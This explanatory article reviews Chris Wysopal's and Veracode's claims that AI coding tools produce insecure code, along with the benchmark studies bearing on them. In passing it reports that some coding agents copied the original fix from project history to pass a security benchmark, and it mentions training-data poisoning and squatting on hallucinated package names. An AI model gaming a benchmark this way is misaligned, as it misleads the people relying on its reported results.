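# Chris Wysopal on the security risks of AI-generated code

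## Who is Chris Wysopal, and why does AI-written code worry him?

Chris Wysopal is an American computer security researcher and a co-founder of Veracode, which sells products that find and fix security flaws in software. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) writes code about as insecurely as people do but in far greater volume, so flaws pile up faster than anyone fixes them. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but he began criticizing insecure software among hackers, well before Veracode existed.

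### From the L0pht to Veracode

Wysopal, a software developer with a degree in computer engineering, joined the L0pht (pronounced "loft") in the 1990s. The L0pht was a group of hackers who shared a workspace in Boston, looked for weaknesses in commercial products and published what they found. Wysopal went by the name Weld Pond. He and another member, Mudge (Peiter Zatko), worked on L0phtCrack, a program that recovered passwords from Microsoft's Windows NT operating system.

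On 19 May 1998, seven members of the group testified, under their hacker names, before the US Senate's Committee on Governmental Affairs. People often call this the first congressional hearing on cybersecurity. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, points out that Congress had already held narrower hearings on specific computer security issues.

The hearing is famous for the group's claim that its seven members could make the internet unusable for the entire country in under 30 minutes. The claim appeared in a written statement printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998). The attack would have stopped the big network carriers, including AT&T and MCI, from passing traffic to one another. The group had confirmed in its own labs that this would work and had told the government. When the chairman, Fred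 Thompson, asked whether the claim was correct, Mudge said yes and added that one of them could do it alone. Wysopal often gets the credit for the claim instead.

Wysopal spoke mostly about software vendors. He told the senators that some would quietly give a fix to a customer who reported a break-in, and release it to everyone else only after enough people had complained. He contrasted them with Kryptonite, a bicycle lock maker that promised up to $1,000 to a customer whose bike was stolen despite a $30 or $40 lock. Software vendors offered no similar guarantee to a business that had built its online shop on their product. He also knew of no vendor that would show a buyer how it had searched its own product for flaws. Mudge said this was because insecure software was cheaper and easier to sell, and the law did not make vendors pay for the damage. In its written statement, the group called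 for independent organisations to test software, but conceded that certification would be slow and expensive.

Eight years later, Wysopal was selling something close to that. The L0pht merged into a security consultancy, @stake, in 2000, and Symantec bought @stake in 2004. In 2006 Wysopal and Christien Rioux, another L0pht member, founded Veracode. Wysopal was its chief technology officer for most of the company's history, and many web pages still list him under that title. Since 2024 he has been its Chief Security Evangelist, and his job is largely to argue in public for better software security.

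### Flaws, fixes and debt

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should not allow. One common kind, SQL injection, occurs when a program inserts whatever a user types directly into a database command. A user who types part of a command where the program expects a name may be able to read or delete other people's records. Such flaws can go unnoticed for years because the program works normally for everyone else.

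Veracode looks for security flaws mainly with static analysis, the automatic inspection of a program without running it. Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to change the code, check that the program works as before and release the new version, a process security people call remediation. Known flaws that stay unfixed for a long time make up an organisation's security debt. Wysopal was writing about security debt as early as 2013, and Veracode now defines it as any flaw that has been open for more than a year.

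A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and code and can write code when asked in ordinary language. When Wysopal first made his case at length, in 2024, developers mostly used LLMs such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot to produce short pieces of code, which they pasted in or accepted. Many developers now use coding agents, which are LLMs with tools for editing files, running programs and testing their own work over many steps.

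### The argument of 2024

In *From HAL to HALT*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, Wysopal started from the material that AI companies train their models on. Much of it is open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. SC Media (2024) quoted him as saying in the talk that "open source ages like milk". He expanded on the point a year later on a podcast, Strike Graph's *AI Coding Hype vs Reality* (2025), explaining that anyone can put code in a public repository and nobody has to check it first. A heavily used project such as the Linux kernel gets plenty of scrutiny, but most get little or none.

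The age of the code that models train on makes this worse. Wysopal gave the example of Java, a programming language from the mid-1990s. Its designers set out to prevent an important family of flaws, those that corrupt a computer's memory. Researchers discovered SQL injection and several other kinds of flaws only three or four years later, and he estimated that many Java programmers didn't start testing for them until about 2005. The code from those years is still online, and models still train on it. He raised the same worry about encryption, because old programs still use methods that experts have abandoned.

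He concluded from this that models would repeat the mistakes of the people whose code they had learned from, as *Code security leader says artificial intelligence mimics human errors* reported (Mitchell, 2024). He cited university research as evidence. According to his slides, researchers at New York University had Copilot generate 1,689 programs and found vulnerabilities in 41% of them, and a team at Wuhan University found security weaknesses in 36% of 435 Copilot snippets from public repositories.

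Press reports got some of this wrong. SC Media wrote that Copilot's code was "41% more likely" to contain vulnerabilities, which compares Copilot with some other author, but the figure on the slide is a share of the programs tested. TechTarget's *Veracode highlights security risks of GenAI coding tools* (2024) reported the 41% as a share but wrongly credited the research to Veracode. It also reported Wysopal's caution that the repository study relied on programmers to label Copilot's code in comments, which they may do incorrectly or not at all.

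The comparison with human programmers is less well supported. Wysopal told TechTarget that a rate of 30% to 40% was "quite similar" to that of human code, but the slide has no human figure next to the Copilot ones. A Stanford study on the same slide found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than developers without one, which suggests that the AI-assisted code is worse, not similar. His argument can hold either way because it depends mostly on the volume of code.

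The Stanford developers who used an assistant were also more confident that their code was secure. Wysopal cited a Purdue University study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. Developers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong. The study measured correctness in general, so it bears only indirectly on security, but it suggests that people are poor at catching a model's errors by reading its output.

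SC Media reported Wysopal's estimate that a developer with an AI assistant writes about 50% more code. It also reported that fix rates were already poor before AI had any effect, and that only about a fifth of applications had an average monthly fix rate above 10% of their flaws. Wysopal called the result "increased vulnerability velocity", meaning that code with a similar number of flaws per line, written faster, produces more flaws per month. He thought that even a large improvement in the models might not be enough. In an interview before the talk, Tanium's *Can We Really ‘Ignore’ GenAI’s Vulnerable Code?* (2024), he said that if AI code had half the density of vulnerabilities, a developer producing three times as much of it would still create a bigger problem.

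### When output doubles

Suppose a company's developers complete 1,000 tasks a month where a careless solution would leave a vulnerability. If 45% of their solutions do leave one, which was the failure rate in Veracode's first published tests of AI-written code, in 2025, the company creates 450 flaws a month. Its staff can keep up if they can fix 500 a month.

If AI then doubles the output to 2,000 tasks a month with the same failure rate, the company creates 900 flaws and still fixes 500, so its backlog grows by 400 every month. After a year the backlog is 4,800 flaws.

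The backlog grows each month by N × r − F, where N is the number of tasks, r is the share of solutions with a flaw, and F is the number of flaws the staff can fix. To keep the backlog steady at 2,000 tasks, the company would have to cut the failure rate to 25% or fix 900 flaws a month. In Wysopal's own case, with three times as much code at half the flaw density, there would be 3,000 × 22.5%, or 675 flaws a month. That is 50% more than the company started with and 175 more than it can fix.

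The example treats all flaws as equally serious and assumes that nobody catches one in review. It also applies a failure rate from a set of test tasks to everyday work, which may be unfair to the models or to the people using them. Finally, it holds F constant while AI speeds up everything else. Wysopal hopes to change F through automated fixing, which Mitchell quoted him as calling "the only way" out.

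### Feedback, and some side risks

Wysopal ended his 2024 argument with a loop he called recursive learning, in which developers publish AI-written code, AI companies collect it to train new models, and those models learn the old models' errors. In SC Media's account, the result was models that spout gibberish, but Wysopal was more tentative with Tanium. He wondered whether perhaps 10% of the code that models learned from would be AI-written in three years, said that people were only starting to understand the effect, and suggested labelling AI-written code so that companies could leave it out of training.

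So far the loop is hard to see in test results. If flawed output were already making new models worse, their security scores should be falling. In *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, Constantin (2026) reported that models passed an average of 56% of Veracode's tests in July 2026, about the same as a year earlier. In late October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported slow progress in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. AI companies may be filtering their training data, or the effect may be small or delayed.

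Wysopal listed several other risks in the talk. An attacker could poison the training data by publishing fake open-source projects full of deliberately insecure code. TechTarget noted that this had not yet happened, and Wysopal thought it would be hard for a model to distinguish malicious code from merely sloppy code. Models also make up the names of packages, the ready-made components that programmers download. An attacker can register one of these names, put malicious code behind it, and wait for a developer to install the package because a model suggested it. Copyright is also a risk, because some open-source licences require anyone who reuses the code to publish their own. Wysopal told Tanium that lawyers were "very worried" about models reproducing such code without identifying its source.

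Wysopal still advised Tanium's readers to use AI coding tools. He told them to "ignore" the fact that the tools write vulnerable code in the same way that companies already ignore it in their developers, that is, to assume the code has flaws, then test for them and fix them.

### What he has added since

By September 2025 Wysopal could cite Veracode's own tests instead of the university studies. On the Strike Graph podcast he called their 45% failure rate "very similar" to a human one, though the host's introduction described the rates as identical. He had also noticed that over about two years, models had gone from writing syntactically correct code roughly half the time to 95% of the time, while their security had not improved, which complicates the training-data explanation. His theory was that AI companies had begun checking that programs build before training on them. If so, a similar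 approach might work for security, with companies training only on code that had passed a security test, or labeling the bad examples as bad.

Wysopal also had a new worry about "vibe coding", where someone describes a whole program and lets the AI write it. Some of the people doing this have never programmed, and he asked, "Who's going to test and fix their vulnerabilities?" He thought vibe coding was fine for making a chart on one's own computer, but not for anything that holds personal data and connects to the internet.

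In 2026 Veracode put more stress on the limits of human attention. In a blog post, *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control*, the company argues that AI "turns insecurity into a throughput problem", and that developers under deadline pressure accept working code they do not fully understand. As they write less of the code themselves, they also get less practice at spotting mistakes. The post urges security chiefs to focus less on the total number of vulnerabilities and more on how fast their organisations create and remove risk. Wysopal (2026) still described the gap as growing in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*, an opinion article for TechRadar on 19 October.

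The larger addition to the 2024 argument concerns old code. That argument was mostly about new flaws arriving too fast on top of an existing backlog. AI has since become much better at finding flaws that have been in programs for years, and attackers can use it as well as defenders. "We are compressing time," Wysopal says in another company post, Veracode's *AI Coding Tools Are Creating a Security Gap We Must Close Immediately*, by which he means that hidden flaws built up over years now come to light in months. Even a company that fixed every new flaw on the day it appeared would have less time to fix the old ones.

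## How does Veracode test AI-written code, and what has it found?

The 45% failure rate that Wysopal cites comes from the first round of Veracode's test, in July 2025. By October 2026 the rate had fallen to 38%. Most failures involve two of the four kinds of flaw tested, and models have had trouble with those two from the start.

### How the test works

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes tests in which a model fills in a few lines that researchers have removed from a short piece of code. A comment in the gap specifies what the missing lines should do. Each task has at least one secure solution and at least one insecure one. In the report's sample task, a Python program asks for a user ID, and the model has to write the code that fetches that user's record from a database.

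There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four kinds of flaw. Veracode identifies the flaws by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of kinds of software flaw:

- SQL injection (CWE-89): the database flaw described earlier, in which a user's text becomes part of a command.
- Cross-site scripting (CWE-80): a web page displays a user's text without neutralising it, so an attacker's script can run in other visitors' browsers.
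- Log injection (CWE-117): the program copies a user's text unfiltered into its log, the running record of what it has done, so an attacker can forge entries.
- Weak cryptography (CWE-327): the program protects data with a method that experts know how to break.

The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode compiles the finished code if the language requires it, then runs its own static analysis tool to look for the flaw in question. Code that fails to compile isn't scanned. A model's security pass rate is the share of tasks in which its code does not contain the flaw.

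Veracode says it chose these four flaws because its scanner detects them accurately, the same request can lead to either secure or insecure code, and they belong to the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most serious categories of web application risk. It left out path manipulation, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening the wrong file, because a model cannot determine which files a particular application should allow.

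### The results so far

Veracode has published five rounds of results. The flaw rates for July and October 2026 come from a blog post, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026). Vonk builds his site with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two top-scoring models. The spring figures come from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

| Round | Models | Average pass rate | Best model | Weak cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
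|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | over 100 | 55% | no ranking | 86% | 80% | 14% | 12% |
| October 2025 | 20 listed | 57% (mean of the listed scores) | GPT-5 Mini, 72% | over 85% | no figure | under 14% | about 12% |
| Spring 2026 | no figure | 55% | no ranking | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 11 new | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% |
| October 2026 | 18 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 18% | 12.6% |

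By July 2026, almost all of the code compiled. In *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), Veracode's release for that round of testing, Wysopal called the security failure rate "a red flag for any organization".

Models do worst in Java by far. They passed 28.5% of the Java tasks in July 2025 and 31% in October 2026, when they passed between 57% and 64% of the tasks in each of the other three languages. Like Wysopal, Veracode blames the old Java code in the training data.

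The size of a model made almost no difference at first. Veracode measures size in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In July 2025, models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and models with more than 100 billion both averaged about 51%. In October 2026, according to Vonk, large models averaged 55% and small ones 51%. Models built specially for coding did no better than general-purpose ones in July 2026, at 51% against 52%.

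In July 2026, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, scored 56%, compared with 51% for the rest. The difference was much larger among OpenAI's models in October 2025, when GPT-5 scored 70% and GPT-5 Mini 72%, while GPT-5-chat, which does not reason, scored 52%. Veracode suggested that the reasoning steps work like an internal code review. It also suspected that OpenAI had trained the models on security tasks, since the company had reported their results in hacking contests.

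Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's o4 Mini also reasons, and it scored 59%, the same as GPT-4.1, which does not. Making o4 Mini reason for longer didn't raise its score. In spring 2026, Veracode found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were no better than GPT-4.1, within the margin of error, so GPT-5's improvement had not carried over to its successors.

### Why SQL injection is easier to avoid than log injection

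In Veracode's sample task, a model could fetch the user's record in either of these ways:

```python
# Insecure: the user's text becomes part of the command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'")

# Secure: the database receives the user's text separately, as data
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

The secure version is safe no matter where `user_id` came from. A model that always writes database queries this way will avoid SQL injection without analyzing the rest of the program. It can avoid weak cryptography in a similar way, because a modern encryption method is always a better choice than a broken one.

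Log injection has no such obvious right answer. Take a line that records a failed login:

```python
logging.warning("Failed login: " + name)
```

If `name` comes from a form on a website, a visitor can type a name, a line break and then "Successful login: admin". The log will show a login that never happened. If `name` comes from a list the company wrote itself, the same line of code is harmless. To tell which, a programmer has to trace the value back through the program, perhaps through several functions and a database. The path a piece of data takes through a program is called its data flow.

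Veracode's scanner is built to trace data flow, which in a large application means working through a great deal of code. In 2025 Veracode thought LLMs were unlikely ever to be able to do this directly. In its view, models clean a value only occasionally, often because programmers in the training examples cleaned values with the same kind of name, such as "username".

Cross-site scripting falls in between. It depends on data flow too, but some coding habits prevent much of it. In JavaScript, for example, a programmer can insert text into a page with `textContent`, which displays it as plain text, instead of `innerHTML`, which treats it as part of the page's code. Vonk reports that Veracode attributed the October 2026 improvement to models recognising patterns like this one. Vonk also paraphrases Wysopal as telling TechTarget that a model needs to identify which inputs come from the user and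 trace where they go, and that the gains on cross-site scripting don't yet prove that models can do this.

This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't cleanly measure whether models can trace data flow. A model could avoid log injection without knowing where a value came from, by removing line breaks from every value before logging it, so failures may reflect a bad habit as much as a lack of understanding. Veracode also says that the tasks contain no context beyond a single function, so models can't tell which values are unsafe. If so, models fail partly because they lack necessary information, which was Veracode's reason for leaving out path manipulation. The sample task provides more context, since it shows the program reading the user's input a few lines below the gap. A coding agent that can open the other files in a project would have even more.

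### Did models really improve in October 2026?

Veracode (2026) described the October results as the first meaningful gain since 2025 and said that the two leaders, at 73%, had broken the "previous high of 68%". But 68% was only the best score of the July round. In November 2025, Veracode (2025) had described GPT-5 Mini's 72% as the highest score it had recorded, and its infographic for the July 2026 round, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), still listed 72% as the previous year's top score. The record therefore rose by one percentage point, less than one task in a test of 80. Even if the tasks were a random sample of such work, a score of 73% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

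The rise in the average from 56% to 62% is harder to assess because the two figures probably cover different sets of models. Vonk calculated from the October scores that 62% is the mean of the 18 models in that round. Veracode described July's 56% as an average across more than 100 models, but that can't be right if coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. The figure does fit the 11 new models in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), six of which scored between 50% and 53%. If 56% is the average for those 11, some of the six-point rise may come from the choice of models.

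The rates for the four flaws barely changed over the same period, with an unweighted average of about 49% in July and 50% in October. Vonk could not reconcile this with the headline. He says Veracode's post on the results, *GenAI Code Security Fall 2026*, acknowledges that the gains are uneven and that the headline needs a caveat, but does not give the weighting behind the headline.

The most likely explanation is that the pass rates for individual flaws cover every model Veracode has tested, while the headline rate covers only the latest ones. Cross-site scripting and log injection make up half of the 80 tasks, so a model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score 50%. To average 62%, the 18 models must have passed at least 24% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks, even if they made no mistakes elsewhere. The published pass rates for those two flaws average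 only 15%. Unless Veracode changed the mix of tasks, those rates cannot be for the same 18 models.

The changes in the averages give an estimate of the new models' pass rates. Veracode had tested more than 150 models by spring 2026, so the total after October would be about 180. To raise the average for cross-site scripting across all 180 from 15% to 18%, the 18 new models would need to pass about 45% of those tasks. The same calculation gives about 18% for log injection and 90% for each of the other two flaws. These estimates are rough because the July figures are rounded, but they average 61%, close to the reported 62%.

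If this estimate is right, the newest models have become much better at avoiding cross-site scripting, and the published rates don't show most of the change. The models would still fail about four log injection tasks in five, so Wysopal's point about following a user's input would still hold. The estimate doesn't fully explain why the headline rate in July 2025 was already 55% while the four flaw rates averaged 48%. Code that failed to compile may explain only part of that gap.

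Comparing models from the same company avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in July 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% in October. That rise is too large to attribute to a change in which models were tested. OpenAI's best scores in the same three rounds were 72%, 68% and 73%. Models did improve, but among the top scorers the improvement was mostly Anthropic catching up to OpenAI's level of a year earlier.

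### The limits of the test

Veracode chose every task because it offers a chance to make a particular mistake. Much everyday code offers no such chance, so a failure rate of 45% does not mean that 45% of AI-written code is vulnerable. Veracode sometimes ignores this in its publicity. In its infographic for July 2026, it says that AI writes about half of all new code and that the 44% failure rate "applies to half a codebase", but nothing in the test supports applying the rate that way.

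The average also depends on the mix of flaws tested. In July 2026, a test with only SQL injection and weak cryptography would have had a pass rate of about 85%, and one with only the other two flaws about 14%. The overall average is near the middle because Veracode gave each flaw the same number of tasks. A flaw that lets an attacker forge a log entry therefore counts as much as one that lets an attacker steal a database. The test also leaves out many other serious problems, such as missing permission checks.

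Another objection is that a developer could ask for secure code. Veracode accepts that models might do better if asked, but replies that programmers often don't realise that a request has security implications. It adds that there are too many possible prompts to test, and that small changes in wording can produce very different answers. For flaws that depend on data flow, it doubts that an instruction would be enough, because the model may still fail to identify which values to clean. These are good reasons for measuring what models do by default, but the results are a poor guide for a company that gives its models security instructions. They also cover models on their own, not coding agents that can test and correct their work.

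The scanner may fail a secure answer by raising a false alarm or pass an insecure one by missing a flaw. It follows data from one function to another but ignores the order in which statements run and which branch the program takes, so it could in principle flag a value that the code has already cleaned. Veracode says that it can check for these four flaws with high accuracy and therefore does not need to review the results by hand.

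Veracode also does not test whether the code works, so a model could pass a database task by never running the query. Veracode's researchers checked a small sample by hand and found such cases extremely rare. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on a study, funded by the security company Checkmarx, that tested both function and security. Only 24% to 36% of the answers worked and avoided the intended flaw. No human programmers took Veracode's test, so it cannot show whether Wysopal is right that people write equally insecure code.

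Veracode also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells the scanner that judges the code, and its announcements end by recommending its products. The first, *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), advised companies to use Veracode Fix, which repairs flaws automatically, along with static analysis and a tool that blocks malicious packages. According to Vonk, the October 2026 post concludes that a mid-range model combined with Veracode's scanner is better than a top model whose code nobody checks. On Veracode's test, that is close to true by definition, because the scanner decides what counts as a flaw. The company has described its method in enough detail for others to build a similar test, but its 2025 report prints only one of the 80 tasks, so outsiders cannot use the report to check the scores.

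## Does more AI-written code mean more vulnerable software?

Veracode's test measures how often a model makes one of four mistakes in a few lines of code. Wysopal's conclusion is about the software that companies run, so it also depends on how insecure human code is, how coding agents do on whole applications, how much of the extra code reaches users, and whether backlogs are growing.

### Are models as insecure as people?

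On Strike Graph's podcast, Wysopal said the 45% failure rate was similar to that of humans, but he cited no test of people on the same tasks. He reasoned that secure code is hard to write because there are hundreds of ways to make a mistake that an attacker can use. He added that Veracode's customers could make the comparison themselves, since they scan their own code with the same tool and know how many vulnerabilities it has.

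The two measures are too different to compare directly. The 45% is a share of tasks that Veracode picked because they can go wrong, while a customer sees a number of flaws per application. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), a yearly report on customers' scans, found a flaw from the OWASP Top 10 in 50% of applications. That figure counts whole applications, and each can give a programmer many chances to make such a mistake. With ten chances and a 45% risk each time, a programmer would make at least one 99.7% of the time. The customers have also already fixed some of their flaws, and AI wrote some of their code.

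Direct comparisons mostly count flaws in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before merging. The security company Xint cites a finding by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, that AI pull requests contain 1.7 times as many issues as human ones. Xint also cites a figure from Test Collab that AI code is up to 2.74 times as likely to introduce cross-site scripting.

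Some of CodeRabbit's gap may exist because AI-written pull requests are larger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written pull requests at one company changed about 56% more lines than the others. If the same was true of CodeRabbit's sample, AI code would have only about 9% more issues per line. That would be close to what Wysopal says, but CodeRabbit counted issues of every kind, so its count is weak evidence about vulnerabilities.

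### Do coding agents do better on whole applications?

In December 2025 the security startup Tenzai asked five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Replit and Devin) to build the same three web applications. Tenzai researcher Ori David published the results in January 2026 under the title "Bad Vibes", according to the blog xhack-net. The prompts specified what each application should do and which technology to use but gave no security guidelines, according to the abstract of Tenzai's talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026). Tenzai searched the 15 programs with three static analysis tools and two AI agents that tested the running applications, and people then checked every finding.

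SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* gives the total as 69 vulnerabilities, while the talk abstract gives 70. Claude Code's applications had 16, Devin's had 14 and the other three agents' had 13 each. Each agent built only three applications, so those differences mean little. David told Holmes and McLaughlin in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that there was no real winner on security.

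None of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. The agents did much worse on authorization, the rules about what each user may see and do. They handled simple rules reasonably well but failed as the rules became more complex, even though the prompts described them in detail. In one task, which Tenzai had designed as a trap, all five agents wrote code that let an attacker make the server send requests to any address.

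Other failures were in business logic, the rules that follow from what a program is for. Four of the five agents built a shop that accepted orders for a negative number of items, and three allowed products with a negative price. The prompts hadn't ruled out negative values. Wysopal had given almost the same example on the podcast a few months earlier, saying that a banking app must not let anyone withdraw a negative amount and that a programmer can't assume the model knows this. Tenzai worried most about what the agents left out, such as a limit on repeated login attempts.

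Xint got similar results from newer models. It examined 27 applications that five Anthropic and OpenAI models had built from scratch, and one large existing application that AI had rewritten. SecurityWeek reported in July 2026 that Xint had expected many injection flaws and found very few. Of its 23 critical findings, 11 were passwords or keys that the AI had written into the code or left at their default values. Flaws that let one user open another user's records made up 11% of the total in the small applications and 28% in the large one. Xint concludes that detailed permissions break down as an application grows, though it examined only one large application.

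These results are compatible with Veracode's, although models passed only 18% of its cross-site scripting tasks in October 2026. Tenzai's agents also often failed to clean users' input, but their applications were safe because the agents built the pages with frameworks, ready-made code that neutralises text before displaying it. Veracode scans a single completed function, whereas Tenzai counted what an attacker could exploit in a finished program. An agent that fails to clean input can therefore do badly on Veracode's test and still produce a safe page, as long as it uses the framework properly.

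Veracode's test would also miss most of what Tenzai found, because none of its tasks involve authorization or business logic. Static analysis has trouble finding such flaws anyway. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* covers a study of coding agents by DryRun, a company with its own code analysis tool. Many of the flaws in that study were in authorization or business logic. A scanner that looks for known bad patterns can't detect that a permission check is missing from one type of connection. Veracode's scanner also traces data flow, but it would still need information about who is supposed to have access.

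### Why working code is often insecure

Academic researchers have built tests that check whether a program works and then attack it. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write the server side of 28 kinds of application in 14 frameworks (392 tasks). Security experts wrote attacks to run against each finished program rather than rely on static analysis, which raises false alarms and misses real flaws. A successful attack proves that the program is vulnerable, but a program that survives may have other flaws. The attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

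*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests coding agents on SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks that is closer to how people use them. The researchers took open-source Python projects in which somebody had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix, removed the whole affected feature and asked an agent to write it again. The tasks cover 79 kinds of flaw, in projects that average 236,000 lines. The agent can read the entire project and run its own code, so it has the context that Veracode's tasks lack.

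| Test | Models or agents | Code that worked | Code that worked and was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, February 2025 | best of 11 models on each measure | 60% | 35% |
| SusVibes, December 2025 | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes, March 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% |
| SusVibes, March 2026 | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| SusVibes and CyberSecEval, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models | 83–95% | 24–36% |

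The March 2026 figures come from a public leaderboard in Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*. Endor Labs found that newer agents sometimes searched a project's history for the original fix and copied it, so it added a check that detects this and corrects the scores. The July figures come from the Checkmarx-funded study that Lagonsin reported, in which the researcher Ilya Kabanov reran SusVibes along with CyberSecEval, a test of short snippets. The addition of the second test makes the two rounds hard to compare, although the July figures look like an improvement. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* gives the 24% to 36% as a share of working code, while Lagonsin gives it as a share of all answers, but most of the working code was insecure under either interpretation.

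One SusVibes task shows how code can work and still be insecure. The agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. The secure version does some dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version replied immediately in those cases, so an attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames exist. Everyone with the right password could still log in, so the code passed its functional tests. Tenzai's shop would also have seemed to work as long as nobody ordered a negative number of items.

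SusVibes can't show how models compare with people, because it only includes tasks that a human programmer got wrong the first time. Its scores, like Veracode's, also don't show how secure everyday code is.

Asking for secure code helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent exactly which kind of flaw to avoid, the share of its solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. In Kabanov's study, a general reminder to follow good security practice added between 1 and 8 percentage points on the SusVibes tasks. Making the models reason harder didn't improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.

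The models did better with a more structured process. When Kabanov made them list the likely threats before writing any code, between 43% and 49% of the answers were working and secure. A security review afterwards raised that to between 47% and 56%, but the process used four to five times as much computing power. In several cases a model named the right defence in its plan and then wrote code without it, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain every failure.

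### How much of the extra code reaches users?

The best evidence on volume comes from a study by He and colleagues of a mid-sized firm that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief called for using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code more than doubled.

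Only part of that was due to AI. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by about 46%, which is close to the 50% that Wysopal assumed in 2024. They call their results an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

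The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise. This is good news about quality, but it doesn't contradict Wysopal, whose argument is about volume. The number of these reversals per developer still grew by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests overall grew by a factor of 1.8 on the same estimate. Reversals are also a poor measure of security, since developers usually undo a change because something has visibly broken. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out harm to quality.

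Meanwhile, people checked less of the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review grew to cover about 84% of pull requests. The drop in human review fits Wysopal's worry about human attention, although the study can't show how many vulnerabilities the AI reviewers missed.

One result counts against Wysopal's argument. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while those for new features grew 2.1 times. If developers can use AI to fix more bugs as well as write more code, a backlog need not grow the way the earlier example suggests. But He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones AI had introduced.

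Merged code doesn't always become a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, so some of the extra code may never expose anyone to an attack. The number of releases could also understate the change, because each release may contain more code than before. Even with only 30% more output, the company in the earlier example would create 585 flaws a month and fix 500.

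Some vulnerable AI-written code has reached the public. Researchers at Georgia Tech search public databases of vulnerabilities, trace each flaw to the change that introduced it and look for signs that an AI tool made that change. They have confirmed 74 cases, 14 of them critical. The true number is probably higher, because they can't identify AI-written code that carries no such sign.

### Is the backlog growing?

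The 2026 edition of Veracode's *State of Software Security*, the largest source on this question, covers 1.6 million applications. The share of organisations with security debt rose from 74% to 82% in a year, and the share with critical debt, meaning old flaws that are both severe and easy to exploit, rose from 50% to 60%. Among applications active for at least a year, the share with debt rose from 42% to 49%.

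Other figures in the report improved. The share of applications with any flaw fell from 80% to 78%, and the time it takes to fix half of all flaws fell from 252 days to 243. The backlog can grow despite these changes, because an application counts once whether it has one flaw or a thousand. Fixing is still slow, and in half of the applications, developers fix no more than 4.4% of open flaws in an average month.

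Veracode says it did not measure how much of the growth is due to AI, because nobody labels AI-written code reliably. It also says that organisations are finding more vulnerabilities because they are testing more widely. Security debt consists of known flaws, so a company that starts scanning its old applications can acquire debt without writing any new code. An organisation also counts as having debt if just one of its applications does, so scanning more applications makes it more likely to be counted.

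Much of the debt in the 2026 edition must also be older than the surge in output that He and colleagues measured. A flaw becomes debt only after it has been open for a year, so these flaws were already open by 2025, and any effect of the surge would show up mainly in later editions. In addition, 66% of the critical debt is in third-party code, mostly open-source components that the companies' own developers did not write, with or without AI.

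Veracode found that the share of flaws that are both severe and likely to be exploited rose from 8.3% to 11.3%. It suggests that AI coding tools may be contributing, citing the models' poor results on cross-site scripting, but later in the same report it calls the rise "likely supply chain related", which would point to third-party components instead. To separate the two explanations, Veracode would need to know which code AI wrote, or to compare the flaws in each team's code before and after the team adopted AI, as He and colleagues did with pull requests.

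## How does he want AI used in defence?

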